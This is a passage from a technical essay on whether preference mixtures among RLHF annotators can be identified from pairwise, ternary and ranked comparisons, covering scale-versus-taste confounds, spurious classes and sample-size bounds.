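| Loved by a minority | 31% | 98% | 53.3% | 44.4% | 40.4% |
| Liked by a majority | 80% | 0% | 53.3% | 44.4% | 38.1% |

The two populations produce the same choice rates on every pair and triple, but most people like the response in only one of them. Only choices from sets of four distinguish the populations. However, Chierichetti and colleagues prove that if the two types are known to be the same size, choices from pairs and triples always identify both types, even when there are only three responses in total.

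Populations like those in the table form a set of measure zero. Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, proved that for two types with any known shares, identification from choices among three or more responses fails only on the zero set of a polynomial, which has no volume. Tang adds that the exceptions remain negligible when the shares are unknown. In that case, three responses give five free choice shares, just enough to match the five unknowns, while four responses give 17 choice shares for seven unknowns.

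Tang also conjectured, from numerical experiments, that two types are always identified with four responses. The 2019 theorem of Zhao and Xia already implies this. They worked out which kinds of partial ranking identify two types without exception when there are at least four responses:

| What annotators report | Does it identify every pair of types? |
|---|---|
| Best of two and best of three | No |
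| Best of two, of three and of four | Yes |
| Their top two, in order, from the full set | No |
| Their top two, in order, plus separate pairwise comparisons | Yes |
| Their top three, in order, from the full set | Yes |

The pairwise theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers almost all two-type populations with at least five responses. Larger choice sets lower that minimum to four and remove the exceptions, which include types with exactly opposite preferences.

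Identifying the types also requires responses to appear together in the same choice set. Chierichetti and colleagues describe two responses that each appeal especially to one of two equally common types. If no choice set contains both responses, a developer cannot tell from the data whether they appeal to the same type or to different ones. When choice sets are small and fixed in advance, the number of sets needed therefore grows with the square of the number of responses. If the developer can choose each set after seeing earlier results, the number needed is proportional to the number of responses.

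### Why full rankings reveal so many types

A full ranking contains more information than a best choice, but some populations still cannot be identified from full rankings. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that such populations of K types exist whenever the number of ranked responses, n, is at most 2K − 1. They also proved that two types are always identified when n is at least four, and conjectured that n ≥ 2K is likewise enough for more than two types.

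Generic identification is much easier. For six or more responses, it holds for up to ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! types, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial:

| Responses ranked | Types that rankings identify for almost all populations | Types at which exceptions are known to exist |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | up to 2 | 4 or more |
| 8 | up to 6 | 5 or more |
| 10 | up to 24 | 6 or more |
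| 12 | up to 120 | 7 or more |

The factorial comes from the same theorem about three-way tables that applied to linked comparisons. Under the Plackett-Luce model, once we know a person's type, how they rank one group of responses is independent of how they rank a separate group. An analyst can therefore divide a single ranking of eight responses into groups of three, three and two, and treat the order within each group as one of three linked answers. The two larger groups have six possible orders each, which is enough for six types.

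These limits apply to a well-known analysis of an Irish election, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Gormley and Murphy (2008) sorted voters into four blocs based on their rankings of five candidates. Identification can fail with four types and five candidates, and the generic identifiability result requires at least six candidates. Different sets of blocs might therefore fit the same votes equally well.

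### What a ranking loses when it is split into pairs

The standard reward loss takes only pairs, so a developer who collects rankings may break each one into pairwise comparisons. This doesn't harm identification when there is a single type, because Plackett-Luce rankings imply Bradley-Terry probabilities for every pair, but with several types it can discard all the extra information that rankings provide for identifying them.

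An example from Chierichetti and colleagues can be applied to a choice among a plain answer, one with a joke and one with an anecdote. In one population, half the people like both additions and half dislike both. In another, half like only the joke and half like only the anecdote. Suppose the reward is 2.2 for an addition that a person likes, −2.2 for one they dislike and zero for the plain answer. Every pair then splits 50/50 in both populations. But 44 percent of the first population choose the plain answer as the best of three, compared with 10 percent of the second, where everyone likes one of the additions. If annotators rank all three answers and the developer shuffles the resulting pairs together, each pair still splits evenly, so the dataset can't distinguish the two populations.

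An analyst who keeps pairs linked to their ranking can still find false types by treating the pairs as independent answers. Zhao and Xia point out that one person's pairwise comparisons can't be independent, because rankings are transitive. Suppose people rank the three answers entirely at random. The joke comes first a third of the time and beats both of the others, and it comes last a third of the time and loses to both. Its two results agree two-thirds of the time, rather than the half expected if they were independent. An analyst who scores wins as 1 and losses as −1 would find a covariance of 1/3 between the results, and might wrongly conclude that people have lasting opinions about jokes. Fitting the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking avoids this error, and it also avoids losing real types, which happens when the ranking is split. Using only pairs with no response in common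 avoids both errors too.

Breaking long rankings into triples can also lose information. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) uses the same pattern as Fishburn's example of short and long, correct and wrong answers. Rankings of any three of the four answers have the same frequencies in both populations. Only a ranking of all four shows whether the person who put the short correct answer first also put the short wrong answer above the long wrong one.

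Fishburn's example is consistent with the result that best-of-two, best-of-three and best-of-four choices identify any two types, because that result depends on noise in people's choices. The Plackett-Luce model assumes that everyone sometimes picks a response they like less, and how often they do so reveals how strongly they prefer one response to another. In Fishburn's example, people always pick the response they like most. As annotators become more consistent, their data come closer to his example, and populations like the ones in it become harder to tell apart without complete rankings.

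### Do people follow one rule for pairs and triples?

The Plackett-Luce model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that a type's odds of picking one response over another stay the same whatever other responses are offered. A famous objection, which Cherapanamjeri and colleagues trace to Gérard Debreu in 1960, concerns a choice between a red bus and a blue one. If a second, identical red bus is added, the model predicts that the blue bus will lose riders, even though people who care only about colour have no reason to switch.

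Two long answers that differ only in wording could cause the same problem. Suppose everyone is indifferent to length but treats the long answers as a single option. They toss a coin between short and long, and if it lands on long, they pick one of the two long answers at random. The short answer then gets half the choices instead of a third. Two equal camps, one that always picks short and one that always picks long, would produce exactly the same data, with even splits on short against long and shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent when all three answers are shown. An analyst who relies on the Plackett-Luce model would therefore find a sharply divided population when nobody has a preference about length. The model gives long answers a head start of log 2 only because it assumes that each has its own independent noise, and so two chances to appeal, which near-copies don't provide.

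Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite work by Benson and colleagues (2016) finding that many datasets of combined choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. But a mixture of types also violates it, even if each type obeys it. Chierichetti and colleagues give the example of researchers choosing whether to submit to a computer vision conference or a machine learning one. When a second machine learning conference opens, it draws papers from the first and hardly any from the vision conference, because vision researchers don't consider either machine learning conference. Violations in the combined data are therefore evidence against a single reward, but they don't show whether the cause is several types or one type that doesn't follow the Plackett-Luce model. A good fit from a mixed logit model doesn't show this either, since mixed logit can approximate any random utility model.

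Some departures are easier to detect. Under any random utility model, adding a response can't raise the share of people who pick an existing one. If more people picked response 2 from all three responses than from 2 and 3 alone, the formula for ranking probabilities would give the ranking 1, 2, 3 a negative probability. Three responses give six such checks, and if all six hold, some distribution over rankings fits the pairs and triples exactly. For example, if adding a poor long answer made a good long answer more popular, no mixture of Plackett-Luce types could explain the data. However, the indifferent people who treat the two long answers as one option would pass all six checks.

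Another check compares the amount of noise in two-way and three-way choices. When feature differences are small, a two-way share shifts from 1/2 by about 1/4 of the average reward difference, and a three-way share shifts from 1/3 by about 2/9 of it. If the same choice rule applies to both formats, the second effect should be 8/9 of the first. A smaller ratio would suggest that people read less carefully when they have three responses to read. The check fails when people have no preference on average, because both effects are then zero.

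The most informative test uses linked comparisons. Repeated pairs and ternary choices provide two different ways to estimate the average of (β·Δ)², and the estimates should agree. In the evenly divided population, people give different answers to a repeated pair 18 percent of the time and pick the short answer over two long ones 44 percent of the time. Both figures imply that the two groups have rewards of about 2.2 in opposite directions. If people are instead indifferent and treat the two long answers as one option, the ternary choices suggest an extreme division, but people give different answers to a repeated pair half the time, which implies no preference.

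This test also addresses a limit of anonymous ternary data that holds even when the Plackett-Luce model is exactly right. Suppose everyone switches at random between wanting short answers and wanting long ones, independently for each question. Every ternary share is then the same as in the population with two lasting camps. The theorem of Fox and colleagues recovers the distribution of tastes across choices, which is a distribution across people only if each person's tastes stay the same from one choice to the next. A developer who gave each person a default length would help the lasting camps, but the default would be wrong half the time for people whose preferences keep switching.

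## What else can look like distinct types?

Suppose every annotator prefers short answers. Half read carefully and pick the short answer 90 percent of the time, while the other half skim and pick it 65 percent of the time. A latent class model will fit this population perfectly with two types of equal size, with reward differences of 2.2 and 0.6. But both groups prefer short answers, so a developer has no reason to give them different answers.

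### One reward, two levels of noise

Comparisons reveal a person's weights only in units of that person's noise. If we divide the noise by a number α, called the scale, people with a higher α choose more consistently, and

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(αβ·Δ).

If everyone has the same β but α takes two values, the population has two coefficient vectors, α₁β and α₂β, and a mixture model will treat them as two types. Asking people the same question twice doesn't help, because how often they contradict themselves also depends only on αβ.

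The test for a single Bradley-Terry reward doesn't help either. In the population above, the short answer beats the medium one 66.3 percent of the time, and the medium answer beats the long one equally often. Under a single Bradley-Terry reward, the odds multiply, so the short answer should beat the long one 79.5 percent of the time, but it actually wins 77.5 percent. The test correctly rejects a single Bradley-Terry model, even though everyone ranks the answers the same way.

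Scale can't explain every difference between classes, because it multiplies all of a person's weights by the same positive factor. A class with weights of 2 on accuracy and 1 on brevity could differ only in scale from a class with weights of 1 and 0.5. If the second class had weights of 1 and −0.5, scale alone couldn't explain the difference. An analyst should therefore compare the direction of the classes' weights before their size.

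### Can scale and taste be separated?

Econometricians have argued for years about whether much of the apparent variation in tastes is really variation in scale. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig et al., 2010) introduced a model that includes both. In the model's simplest form, each person's weights are a random taste vector multiplied by a random scale. Other researchers then interpreted the fitted scale as a measure of how consistently people choose.

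Hess and Rose argued in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012) that this interpretation is mistaken. A mixed logit with correlated weights already allows for scale differences, since a high α makes all of a person's weights larger together. Adding a separate random scale only changes which distributions the product αβ can follow.

Hess and Rose's example uses a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made up to eight choices each between two routes that differed in time and cost. With normally distributed, correlated weights, adding a random scale raised the log-likelihood by about 307 for one extra parameter. Earlier researchers would have taken this as evidence of scale differences. Hess and Rose then used lognormal distributions, because the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal. They compared two five-parameter models. One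 with correlated tastes and no separate scale reached a log-likelihood of −9,326.70, and one with uncorrelated tastes and a random scale reached −9,326.45. The two models fit the choices about equally well, even though the correlation between the weights comes from taste in the first and from scale in the second.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, extend the argument to the scale-adjusted latent class model, which divides people into taste classes and levels of consistency. With three of each, it is an ordinary nine-class model in which the classes form three sets of three, and the weights within each set are proportional. Applied researchers often say that this model separates differences in taste from differences in consistency, as in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*, a British health study. Hess and Train argue that the estimated scale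 captures anything that makes the weights within a taste class rise and fall together. They are right that the choices alone can't identify the cause.

The opposite mistake is to merge groups that have different tastes. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated two groups of 5,000 people. The first group cared about four attributes, while the second cared about only two of them and chose more noisily. A standard test did not reject the hypothesis that the groups had the same tastes at different scales (p = 0.9995). The combined model then gave the second group weights on two attributes that it ignored. Davis and colleagues believe that scale-adjusted models can separate scale from taste, but their simulation shows that noise can hide a difference in taste.

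Hess and Rose suggest, among other things, relating scale to measured variables and collecting other evidence about how consistently people choose. *Linking response quality to survey engagement* (Hess and Stathopoulos, 2013) takes the second approach. Either approach needs a variable that affects consistency but not taste. Engagement may not qualify if annotators who read more carefully also value detail more.

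### Consistency that depends on the annotator or the prompt

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, relate scale to measured variables in RLHF. Everyone has the same reward weights β, but the scale depends on information c about the annotator, such as age:

P(A ≻ B | x, c) = σ(s(c) β·Δ), where s(c) = g₀(c) + γ·g(c).

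The analyst chooses the function g₀ and the list of functions g before estimating β and γ. Without g₀, doubling γ and halving β would leave every choice probability unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore require g₀ to be nonzero somewhere.

The algebra shows that a slightly stronger condition is necessary. Suppose β and γ fit the exact probabilities, and so do β′ and γ′. If the feature differences vary in every direction and choices aren't pure guesses, β′ must equal kβ for some number k, and

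(1 − k)g₀(c) = (kγ′ − γ)·g(c) for every c.

If g₀ is not a weighted sum of the functions in g, and none of those functions is redundant, then k is 1 and both the reward and the scale are identified. But if g₀ is the constant 1 and g also contains a constant, k can take other values. Both are identified, for example, if g₀ is 1 and g is the annotator's age minus 40. The scale of a 40-year-old is then 1 by definition, and the reward is measured in units of a 40-year-old's noise.

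This result relies on everyone having the same reward, which matters most when the scale is negative. Liu and colleagues allow negative scales and describe annotators with them as non-expert or even adversarial. But a scale of −1 turns β into −β, which is also the reward of someone who sincerely has the opposite preferences. If most people want short answers and older people want long ones, the model will classify the older people as adversarial.

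Consistency can also depend on the prompt, since two proofs may be harder to compare than two jokes. If the reward can be any function of the prompt and response, we can double all the rewards for one prompt and halve that prompt's scale without changing any choice probabilities. Fixing the feature weights across prompts makes it possible to estimate how the scale varies. However, if people care less about every feature on some prompts, that difference will look like noise.

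Differences between prompts can also look like differences between people. Suppose everyone picks the short answer 90 percent of the time on easy prompts and 65 percent of the time on hard ones. If half the prompts are hard and the analyst pools the anonymous comparisons, the data look the same as those from the careful and careless annotators. Linked comparisons can distinguish the two cases by showing whether inconsistent choices are concentrated among certain annotators or on certain prompts.

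### Types or a continuum?

A population can also vary smoothly, without any groups at all. Suppose each person has their own probability of picking the short answer, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. If each person answers the same question three times, half the population will pick short the first time, a third will pick it the first two times, and a quarter will pick it all three times. Two equal types that pick it 21 and 79 percent of the time produce exactly the same figures. More answers per person call for more types:

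| Answers per person | Types that fit exactly | How often each type picks short | Share of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 21%, 79% | 50%, 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 11%, 50%, 89% | 28%, 44%, 28% |
| 7 | 4 | 7%, 33%, 67%, 93% | 17%, 33%, 33%, 17% |

In general, K types can reproduce the answers from any smooth distribution of preferences when each person answers one question 2K − 1 times. The same number of answers identifies K types if we assume there are no more than K. An analyst who makes that assumption will therefore find a unique set of types, with exact shares, in a population that has no distinct types. One more answer per person can reveal the mistake, but the difference is small. With K = 2, 20.0 percent of the smooth population pick the short answer four times in a row, compared with 19.4 percent of the population with two types.

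Varying the features helps in principle, because Li and colleagues' theorem also rules out continuous alternatives when its conditions hold. But a continuous range of preferences and a few distinct types can still produce almost the same choice rates. Suppose the weight on a feature follows a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. When two responses differ by one unit of that feature, people choose the one with more of it 84.5 percent of the time. If there are instead two equally common types, with weights of 1 and 3, they choose it 84.2 percent of the time.

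Comparisons on real data have not settled which kind of model is generally better. In *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012), Keane and Wasi tested five models, including latent class and normal mixed logit, on ten datasets. According to Hess and Train, different assumptions about how tastes are correlated fit different datasets best.

### Choosing the number of types

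Analysts usually fit models with one type, two types and so on, then compare them with an information criterion. The most common is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

BIC = −2 log L + q log n,

where L is the likelihood, q is the number of parameters and n is the sample size. The model with the lowest BIC wins. A low BIC means that the extra types improve the fit enough to justify their parameters, but it doesn't explain why they do.

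Magidson's *An improved latent class (LC) paradigm to obtain meaningful segments* (2018) illustrates the problem using a survey on 15 principles for healthcare reform. Health economists expected three groups, one favouring equity, one value for money and one investment in future health. But the BIC fell with every added class, from 22,566 with one class to 20,716 with six. In the four-class model, the largest class contained 39 percent of respondents and had weights close to zero. Setting those weights to exactly zero improved the BIC, so one of the four "types" consisted of people whose choices looked random. The BIC still fell as classes were added when the model allowed for different levels of consistency. Magidson chose three classes based on where the improvements levelled off and whether the extra class added anything new, which is partly a matter of judgement.

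Collecting more data can make the problem worse. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied Bayesian models that estimate the number of groups. They proved that if the assumed shape of each group is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number of groups goes to zero as the sample grows, because the model keeps adding groups to correct the error. If the analyst caps the number of groups, the estimate typically moves to the cap. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) calls errors in the assumed shape "frequent, perhaps even invariable, in practice".

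The theorem of Cai and colleagues covers Gaussian mixtures and similar models. It doesn't carry over directly to a fixed set of comparisons, where the number of possible answer patterns limits how many types the data can distinguish. The same mechanism could still produce spurious preference types. If annotators' errors don't follow the logistic curve, adding types can improve the fit by changing the shape of the model's predicted curve.

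Another approach is to hold back some data and check how well each model predicts it, which allows a direct comparison between a latent class model and a continuous one. Predicting the choices of new annotators tests the estimated distribution of tastes, while predicting the same annotators' choices on new prompts tests whether the types carry over to those prompts. In both cases, a model with four types may predict best even if tastes are continuous, because four points can approximate a continuum well.

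A third approach avoids assuming a logistic curve. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2013), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of the Number of Components in Multivariate Mixtures*, start from a table of linked answers. Its rows list the possible answers to one group of questions, its columns list the possible answers to another, and each cell gives the share of people with that combination. If answers are independent within each type, the table is

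P = p₁a₁b₁ᵀ + … + p_K a_K b_Kᵀ,

where a_k and b_k list type k's answer probabilities for the two groups of questions. Each term has rank one, so the rank of P can't exceed the number of types. In the evenly divided population from the beginning, two answers to the same question give a table with 0.41 in two opposite corners and 0.09 in the other two. Its determinant is 0.41² − 0.09² = 0.16. This isn't zero, so there must be at least two types. If everyone guesses, every cell is 0.25 and the determinant is zero.

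Real tables contain sampling error, so Kasahara and Shimotsu test whether the rank could be zero, then one, then two, and stop at the first value they can't reject. In a small sample the test may stop too early. The table also can't reveal more types than it has rows or columns, which is eight of each when every person makes six comparisons, divided into two groups of three. A continuum will usually give the highest possible rank in any table, although a finite sample may not show it. Careful and careless annotators count as separate types here too. Dependence between answers that the model ignores, such as people remembering what they chose before, also gets counted as extra types.

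### Answers without a stable preference

Some annotations may not reflect a lasting preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and often form preferences on the spot. In the PRISM dataset, they found 683 pairs of ratings that the same person had given to similar content, and 136 of these pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

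In 44 of those 136 cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases showed no real preference and 14 showed preferences formed on the spot. For example, one annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. These proportions apply only to cases that were already inconsistent, not to annotations in general. Ratings may also be less stable than comparisons, since someone can use a rating scale differently from one day to the next and still prefer the same response.

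Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Less consistent annotators rated content as less harmful, by an average of 13 points, and removing the least consistent ones changed the majority judgement on 18.6 percent of prompts. A mixture model might therefore find a "permissive" type that consists partly of people with unstable answers. The link between consistency and harm ratings could also be partly an artifact of the ratings' upper limit, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the differences in consistency, which is discouraging for models like Liu and colleagues' that predict an annotator's scale from such information.

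Unstable answers affect the estimated types differently depending on their cause. People who answer at random form a class with weights near zero, like the one in Magidson's survey, while people who adopt a preference for a single session still look like a lasting type.

Position effects can look exactly like opposing tastes. Suppose nobody cares about length, but half the annotators pick the first response 90 percent of the time and the other half pick the second response 90 percent of the time. If the short answer always appears first, their choices will be identical to those of the population evenly divided over length, however many times each annotator repeats the comparison. Randomising the order removes the link between position and length, and recording the order lets the analyst estimate each group's position habit separately.

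Fatigue makes choices noisier as a session goes on, so people who label more comparisons may appear to be a separate type with weaker preferences. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, a Dutch study, lets noise vary with the order and kind of task and treats that variation as a difference in behaviour rather than preference. An RLHF analyst could do the same by recording when each annotator made each comparison.

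Differences in how annotators interpret the task are harder to detect. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. Each annotator may apply one meaning consistently, so repeating questions won't reveal the problem, but rewriting the instructions might. If two types disappear when the instructions define "helpful", the annotators were probably answering different questions. If the types remain, it is more plausible that their preferences really differ.

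### When is a class worth naming?

Names can make a statistical class seem more substantial than the evidence justifies. *Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision‐Making* reports choice experiments about primary healthcare. Two classes fitted best for an acute health problem and three for a routine examination. The paper calls the three classes "money savers", "GP appreciators" and "ambivalent choosers", and also calls one of the acute classes "money savers". To find out whether the same people are money savers in both experiments, we would need to check whether membership in one class predicts membership in the other.

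For preference types, the most useful check is whether a person's class predicts their later choices on new prompts. In the evenly divided population, someone who picks the short answer on one prompt should pick it on another 82 percent of the time. When the two prompts are a month apart, that figure should stay about the same if the preference is lasting, but fall to 50 percent if it was only a habit for the session. Ghafouri and colleagues list similar signs of a real preference, including stability over time, consistent answers when the wording changes, and the ability to predict behaviour.

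A class can pass all these tests and still not matter to a developer deciding what to show people. It matters only if its members would be better served by a different response. For example, some annotators may be consistently more careful than others for years, and knowing which ones are careful would improve predictions of their choices. But if both groups prefer short answers, telling them apart doesn't change which response the developer should show.

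## How many people and how many comparisons are needed?

A developer collecting comparisons chooses the number of people, N, and the number of answers from each person, t. The number of types, K, depends on the population. A dataset of 100,000 answers could come from 100,000 people who each answer once or from 1,000 people who each answer 100 times, and the second dataset can reveal types that the first does not.

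### Why more people can't replace more answers

Suppose each person answers the same question t times and has their own probability p of picking the short answer. We want to know how p varies across the population. Statisticians often measure the error in such an estimate with the earth mover's distance, which is the average amount we would have to change people's probabilities to turn the estimated population into the true one. If p is 0.50 for everyone and we estimate 0.45, the distance is 0.05.

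With three answers per person, we can't distinguish two equal camps that choose short 90 and 10 percent of the time from the population in which 32 percent always choose short, 32 percent always choose long and 36 percent guess. These populations are 0.21 apart, so any estimate is at least 0.10 away from one of them, no matter how many people answer.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, proved that for every number t of answers per person, any method has an expected error above 1/(4t) on some population, however many people take part. This is because the frequencies of a person's t answers depend only on the first t moments of p, and two populations can share those moments while being at least 1/(2t) apart.

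Their method estimates the t moments and looks for a population that matches them. Its error is at most π/t plus a term that shrinks as 1/√N but grows roughly as 3^t, so with enough people the error falls in proportion to 1/t. The constants are loose, and with ten answers per person π/t is still 0.31. The obvious alternative treats each person's observed share as their true share, and its error falls only as 1/√t. If everyone guesses at random, this alternative has an error of 0.25 with three answers per person and 0.11 with twelve, because it counts chance variation as differences between people.

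In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) studied the distribution of p that makes the observed answers most likely. With t answers from each of N people, its worst-case error falls as 1/t while t is at most about log N, and then as 1/√(t log N). No method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor. They proved the second rate for t up to roughly N^(2/9), or 21 answers each for a million people, and they expect it to hold up to about N^(2/3).

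Because of the logarithm, recruiting more people is a poor substitute for asking each person more questions. At the second rate, doubling the number of answers per person reduces the error as much as squaring the number of people, for example from a million to a trillion.

These are worst cases, and some populations are much easier to identify. Tian and colleagues point out that two tosses per coin are enough to recognise a large collection of fair coins, just as two answers per person are enough to recognise a population in which everyone guesses.

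The 1/(4t) floor also holds only if we assume nothing about the population. If there are at most K types and each person answers at least 2K − 1 times, the error shrinks to zero as N grows, but slowly.

### The cost of each extra type

Rabani, Schulman and Swamy (2012), in *Learning Mixtures of Arbitrary Distributions over Large Discrete Domains*, proved that with 2K − 1 answers per person, the number of people needed can grow exponentially with K. Collecting ten times as many answers from each person, or any other multiple that stays fixed as K increases, doesn't remove the exponential growth.

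Their proof uses pairs of populations with K types each whose first 2K − 2 moments are identical and whose later moments are nearly identical. In one such pair for K = 2, a quarter of the first population picks the short answer 10 percent of the time and the rest pick it 63 percent of the time. In the second population, a quarter pick it 90 percent of the time and the rest pick it 37 percent of the time. With one or two answers per person, both populations give the same distribution of answers. With three answers per person, 19.1 percent of the first population and 21.9 percent of the second pick the short answer all three times.

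We can build similar pairs of populations with more types. For K types in each population, we space 2K probabilities evenly between 10 and 90 percent, assign them alternately to the two populations, and choose the types' shares so that the first 2K − 2 moments match. The last column of the table gives roughly how many people the best possible test would need to identify the right population 95 percent of the time.

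| Types | Answers per person | Gap between neighbouring types | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 53 points | 190 |
| 3 | 5 | 32 points | 16,000 |
| 4 | 7 | 23 points | 1.5 million |
| 5 | 9 | 18 points | 160 million |

Each extra type multiplies the number of people by about 100, even though each person also answers two more times.

Much longer sessions greatly reduce the total number of answers needed. With 100 answers per person, the standard error of a person's observed share is at most 5 percentage points, so four types 23 points apart would form visible clusters. A few dozen people would then be enough to tell the two four-type populations apart, with a few thousand answers in total instead of ten million. In general, Rabani and colleagues show that if the types are at least about 1/K apart, roughly K² log K answers per person reduce the number of people needed to about K³.

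Not everyone has to answer that many questions. Suppose the developer has a pool of questions and draws each person's questions from it at random. The algorithm of Rabani and colleagues uses some people who answer one question, some who answer two and some who answer 2K − 1. The first two groups must grow almost in proportion to the size of the pool. The size of the third group is exponential in K and also depends on the accuracy required, the smallest type's share and how different the types are, but not separately on the size of the pool. *Learning Arbitrary Statistical Mixtures of Discrete Distributions* (2015) also uses groups of people who give one, two or many answers.

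The exponential data requirement comes from types that differ only in degree, so it can be avoided. On a single question, every type is a point on the line from "always long" to "always short", and several points on a line are hard to separate. With several questions, types can differ in kind. If no type's list of answer probabilities is a weighted sum of the others' lists, some algorithms need only a few answers per person and a number of people that grows polynomially with K. Rabani and colleagues point out that some such assumption is necessary. Five types with distinct views on accuracy, tone, length, politics and humour could therefore take much less data to find than five types that like short answers to varying degrees.

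### When types nearly coincide

Part of the growth in the table comes from the shrinking gaps between types. We can isolate this effect by holding K at two and moving the types closer together. Suppose half the population picks the short answer 45 percent of the time and the other half picks it 55 percent of the time. Then 50.5 percent of people give the same answer twice, compared with 50 percent if everyone picks at random. With 10,000 people, the standard error of that share is half a percentage point, as large as the difference. If the gap between the types halves, the difference falls to an eighth of a percentage point, and the developer needs 16 times as many people to detect it as reliably.

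Detecting that a population is divided is easier than estimating each camp's size and preferences, which also requires distinguishing one divided population from another. When the range in the two-type example above shrinks from 10–90 percent to 30–70 percent, every gap halves and the number of people needed rises from 190 to about 13,000. For small gaps, each further halving multiplies that number by 64.

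Heinrich and Kahn (2015), in *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation*, prove that this behaviour is general. If we know only that there are at most K types, the worst-case error shrinks as

N^(−1/(4K − 2)).

With K types, the error shrinks as N^(−1/(4K−2)), where N is the amount of data. The exponent uses 4K − 2, as in the theorem and its proof, although 4K + 2 appears in some of the paper's remarks. For one type the rate is N^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times as much data. For two types it takes 64 times as much, and for three types 1,024 times.

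The theorem also gives the error rate when an analyst allows for too many types. Near a population with K₀ types, a model with up to K types has a worst-case error of order N^(−1/(4(K − K₀) + 2)). The rate is N^(−1/2) if the number of types is exactly right and they stay well apart, but it slows to N^(−1/6) if the model allows one type too many.

A widely cited 1995 paper by Chen put the rate at N^(−1/4) for any number of types. Heinrich and Kahn traced the error to a step where Chen overlooked that several types can merge into one. Chen's argument still holds for comparing a nearby mixture with one fixed population, as when we ask whether people at 45 and 55 percent differ from people who all guess. It fails when both populations can vary.

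The theorem assumes that types differ in a single bounded number and that the probability of the data varies smoothly with that number. It also requires a strong form of identifiability that a fixed number of yes-or-no answers doesn't strictly satisfy. But the slow rate comes from the same matching of moments as in the two-type example, so it also applies to K types on one question when each person answers at least 2K − 1 times.

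Although the worst-case rates are slow, Heinrich and Kahn also construct an estimator whose error eventually shrinks as N^(−1/2) for any fixed population with finitely many types. This faster rate begins only once the sample is large enough to separate the types, which can require a great many observations. They estimate that three types within a distance δ of one another need about δ^(−10) observations, so moving them ten times closer multiplies the requirement by ten billion. They advise experimenters to choose measurements that keep the groups far apart, even if this leaves fewer observations.

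Estimates converge more slowly when the amount of noise is unknown. *Uniform Convergence Rates for Maximum Likelihood Estimation under Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) reports that the best worst-case rate for K bell-shaped groups with a common but unknown variance is N^(−1/(4K)). For two groups, this is N^(−1/8), compared with N^(−1/6) when the variance is known.

### Nearly opposite types

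Anonymous comparisons have their own bad neighbourhood, around populations of equal and opposite types. The earlier example with weights β and −0.9β was one case. More generally, suppose half the population has weights β and the other half has −(1 − g)β, so that g measures how far the second group is from being the exact opposite of the first. With x = β·Δ, the share preferring A is

½σ(x) + ½[1 − σ((1 − g)x)] ≈ ½ + ½g·x·σ(x)[1 − σ(x)]

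for small g. The last term is largest when x is about 1.5, where it equals 0.11g. The standard error of a share near one half is 0.5/√M for M comparisons, so the departure reaches two standard errors at about 80/g² comparisons. The exact figures are:

| Second group's weights | Largest departure from 50% | Comparisons for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5β | 7.5 points | 180 |
| −0.8β | 2.5 points | 1,600 |
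| −0.9β | 1.2 points | 7,200 |
| −0.95β | 0.6 points | 30,000 |
| −0.99β | 0.1 points | 790,000 |
| −β | 0 | no number is enough |

The figures in the table are optimistic. They assume that every comparison uses the most informative pair of responses. Even then, a test with a threshold of two standard errors would miss a departure of this size about half the time.

A share of 51.2 percent could also mean that everyone slightly prefers A, but then the share would keep growing as the feature difference between the responses increased. With two camps at β and −0.9β, the share falls to 50.1 percent when the feature difference is nearly four times as large, because almost everyone chooses the response their camp prefers. About 35,000 comparisons, split between the two feature differences, would make this drop equal to two standard errors.

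The same division can be detected with far less data using other question formats. On the question where the share is 51.2 percent, 71 percent of people would give the same answer twice, so about two dozen people answering twice would reach two standard errors. If the developer adds a second copy of B and the Plackett-Luce model holds, 41 percent of people pick A, compared with a third if people were not divided, and about 150 choices are enough. The signal in both formats barely changes as g goes to zero, because it doesn't depend on the difference between the camps' strengths.

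### Guarantees for whole sets of responses

The calculations so far concern one or two questions. For choice models over many responses, Tang observes that almost all learning methods are empirical and that there are few provable results. The main provable results assume a fixed list of n responses and give each response a separate score for each type, so they don't cover rewards that depend on features.

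Oh and Shah, in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, give a guarantee for linked comparisons. Each person compares a few pairs, drawn at random from a fixed list of pairs that connects all the responses. The algorithm measures how answers to different questions go together, two and three at a time. A tensor decomposition splits these patterns into one component per type, which gives each type's choice probabilities, and a ranking method then converts the probabilities into scores. For types of similar size, the number of people grows as

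K^3.5 · n³ · (log n)⁴.

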